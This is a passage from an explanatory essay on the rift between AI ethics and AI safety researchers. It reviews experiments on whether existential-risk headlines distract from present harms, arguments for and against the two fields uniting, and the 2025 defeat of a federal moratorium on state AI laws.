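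Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks from AI, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table gives the effect of reading about existential risk. The adjusted P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

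| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
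| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

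The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing existential harm. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm rose, but only one increase was statistically significant. The seventh rating, the perceived impact of immediate harm in Study 2, fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Crawford's argument would predict such a fall, but it did not recur in the larger third study. In every group of that study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

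The paper's title is stronger than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes summarized the results fairly in telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

The experiments can't settle the dispute about money or lawmakers' time. A participant could rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a ministry can't spend the same million euros twice, and lawmakers can't hold two hearings in the same hour. The participants also read a few headlines once and answered immediately, so the experiments don't test the effects of repeated coverage. A newspaper that prints a story about extinction every week may have no room for one about a faulty welfare program, so its readers may never hear of the program. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large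 Language Models* (2026) notes that the result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

People who want the public to demand stricter control of advanced AI may have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not led to lasting public engagement. They report that concern rises more when campaigners talk about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health.

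### Whether a divided field loses influence

Stix and Maas assume that experts influence policy much more when they present a united front. If researchers believe that only one group can get a minister's attention, they may undermine each other, and the minister may come to see them as rival interest groups. Stix and Maas thought the matter urgent in 2021 because AI policy was still new and officials had not yet settled on how to describe its problems. They support their argument with three cases.

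- **Nanotechnology.** In 2003 the engineer Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley had a public dispute that turned the field into a caricature of two irreconcilable sides. Stix and Maas think that researchers missed a chance to involve politicians in developing the technology responsibly.
- **Recombinant DNA.** When scientists learned to combine genes from different organisms, some feared new infectious diseases. Biologists and lawyers met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed on common safety standards, which helped to start an informed public debate.
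- **Missile defence.** An early American plan for international control of nuclear weapons failed in 1946. In the following two decades, natural and social scientists came together against anti-ballistic missiles, which they thought would upset nuclear deterrence. They agreed on concrete goals, kept in touch with Soviet colleagues and persuaded American officials, which prepared the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

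Three selected cases can show that unity sometimes helps, but not how often. In the two successes, the experts also had something specific to agree on, laboratory rules in one case and opposition to a single weapon in the other. Drexler and Smalley disagreed about whether certain molecular machines were possible at all, and agreeing to be more polite would not have resolved that. More recent cases suggest that division need not prevent legislation. The EU regulated recruitment software and the most capable models in the same Act, and California passed SB 53 while experts were still arguing about which risks mattered most.

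A divided field may leave gaps in the rules. According to Silva and Oduro, most frontier developers' safety frameworks have no trigger for a model that systematically disadvantages Black users in housing or employment. They name NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. Laws against discrimination still require someone to address this harm, but without a trigger, a developer's own process may never stop a release because of it.

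### Agreement on a policy without agreement on the reasons

Stix and Maas do not expect the two groups to settle their differences. They propose "incompletely theorized agreements", a term from constitutional law for cases where people support the same decision for different reasons. Such an agreement makes sense when the underlying dispute looks unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a precedent, since its supporters did not have to agree on where rights come from.

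One of their examples concerns tools that governments or companies use to monitor people and influence what they see and think. Suppose a parliament is considering a bill that would require agencies to get a court's permission before using such a tool and would create a public register of who operates it. A privacy campaigner could support the bill because the police already use similar software against innocent people. Someone concerned about the far future could support it because a regime with much better tools might make its values permanent. The two could draft the bill together and testify at the same hearing without ever discussing which danger is worse.

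Their agreement might fail when a new question arises. If another bill let the government monitor privately owned computers for signs of dangerous AI development, the second person might welcome it and the first might oppose it. Stix and Maas recognise this weakness. People who never examined their disagreement may not know which questions would divide them, and changes in AI may raise those questions quickly.

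They also admit that such an agreement is a stopgap, and that ending the discussion early may prevent both groups from finding a policy they would have liked better. The proposal also assumes that AI policy is urgent, which some people dispute. The worst result would be agreement on a vague phrase such as "AI developers should ensure responsible development". Unlike "Certify AI products that pass these three tests", it gives a company almost no guidance, yet it leaves everyone with the impression that the matter is settled.

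Hiring technical staff for government suits this approach especially well. Baum (2016) observed that weak links between governments and AI researchers, along with high industry salaries, left officials poorly equipped for both kinds of problem.

### Reasons to remain separate

Stix and Maas oppose a full merger, since variety is generally good for a science and some policies matter to only one group. The two fields also need different skills. Of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro classified, 94% rely on automated measurements and 38% examine the inside of a model, while about 1% study people. Ethics researchers are about ten times as likely to study people and audit AI systems. Someone who can trace a computation through a neural network may be poor at interviewing tenants whom a landlord's software rejected, and the reverse is at least as likely. Roytburg and Miller want some conference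 events to require technical and social scientists to write papers together. This would add links to their co-authorship network but might not improve the research.

A merger could also hide a conflict over priorities. Roytburg and Miller suggest joint tests in which a model has to treat different groups fairly and resist attempts to get round its safeguards. Requiring a model to pass both parts could expose disagreements that an average score would hide. If one filter scores 95 for blocking dangerous requests and 70 for treating dialects fairly, and another scores 85 and 80, both average 82.5, but the two camps might reasonably disagree about which one a company should use.

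Some critics disagree with AI safety researchers about more than priorities. Silva and Oduro argue that these researchers' idea of humanity excludes Black people, so the researchers call a harm a catastrophe or mere bias depending on whom it affects. Adding a test for racial bias to the existing safety agenda would not satisfy Silva and Oduro, because they also object to who sets the agenda. Even readers who doubt their account of the researchers' motives can see why they would not want to join the field on its present terms.

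Häggström thinks the central dispute is about facts. The AI researcher Meredith Whittaker has called existential risk from AI a "ghost story". If she is right, money spent on it should go elsewhere, and if she is wrong, attempts to end the discussion are dangerous. More joint papers would not settle whether she is right. He also wants people to stop using "near-term" and "long-term" as names for the two fields, because many experts now expect the critical advances within years.

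Still, Häggström ends by urging the two groups to unite, because both want caution and face opponents who want companies to develop AI with as little regulation as possible. But who counts as an ally evidently depends on the question, since he also describes a 2023 debate in which Yann LeCun, whom he counts among these opponents, and the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued together that AI posed no existential risk.

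Some organisations already work on both near-term harms and extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute, which was founded to reduce extreme risks, began working with Florida's state agencies in March 2026 on harm from AI companion apps. They planned a form for reporting such harm and training for crisis counsellors.

In a larger case, Republicans in the US Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a 2025 budget bill. It threatened state rules against discriminatory software as well as any on frontier models. Civil rights and child-safety groups opposed it, and so did Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who argued that AI was advancing too quickly for such a long ban. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The opponents only had to agree that states should be free to regulate AI, even if they disagreed about what to regulate. They would have divided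 again over whether a state should spend its next AI budget on auditing landlords' software or inspecting frontier developers.
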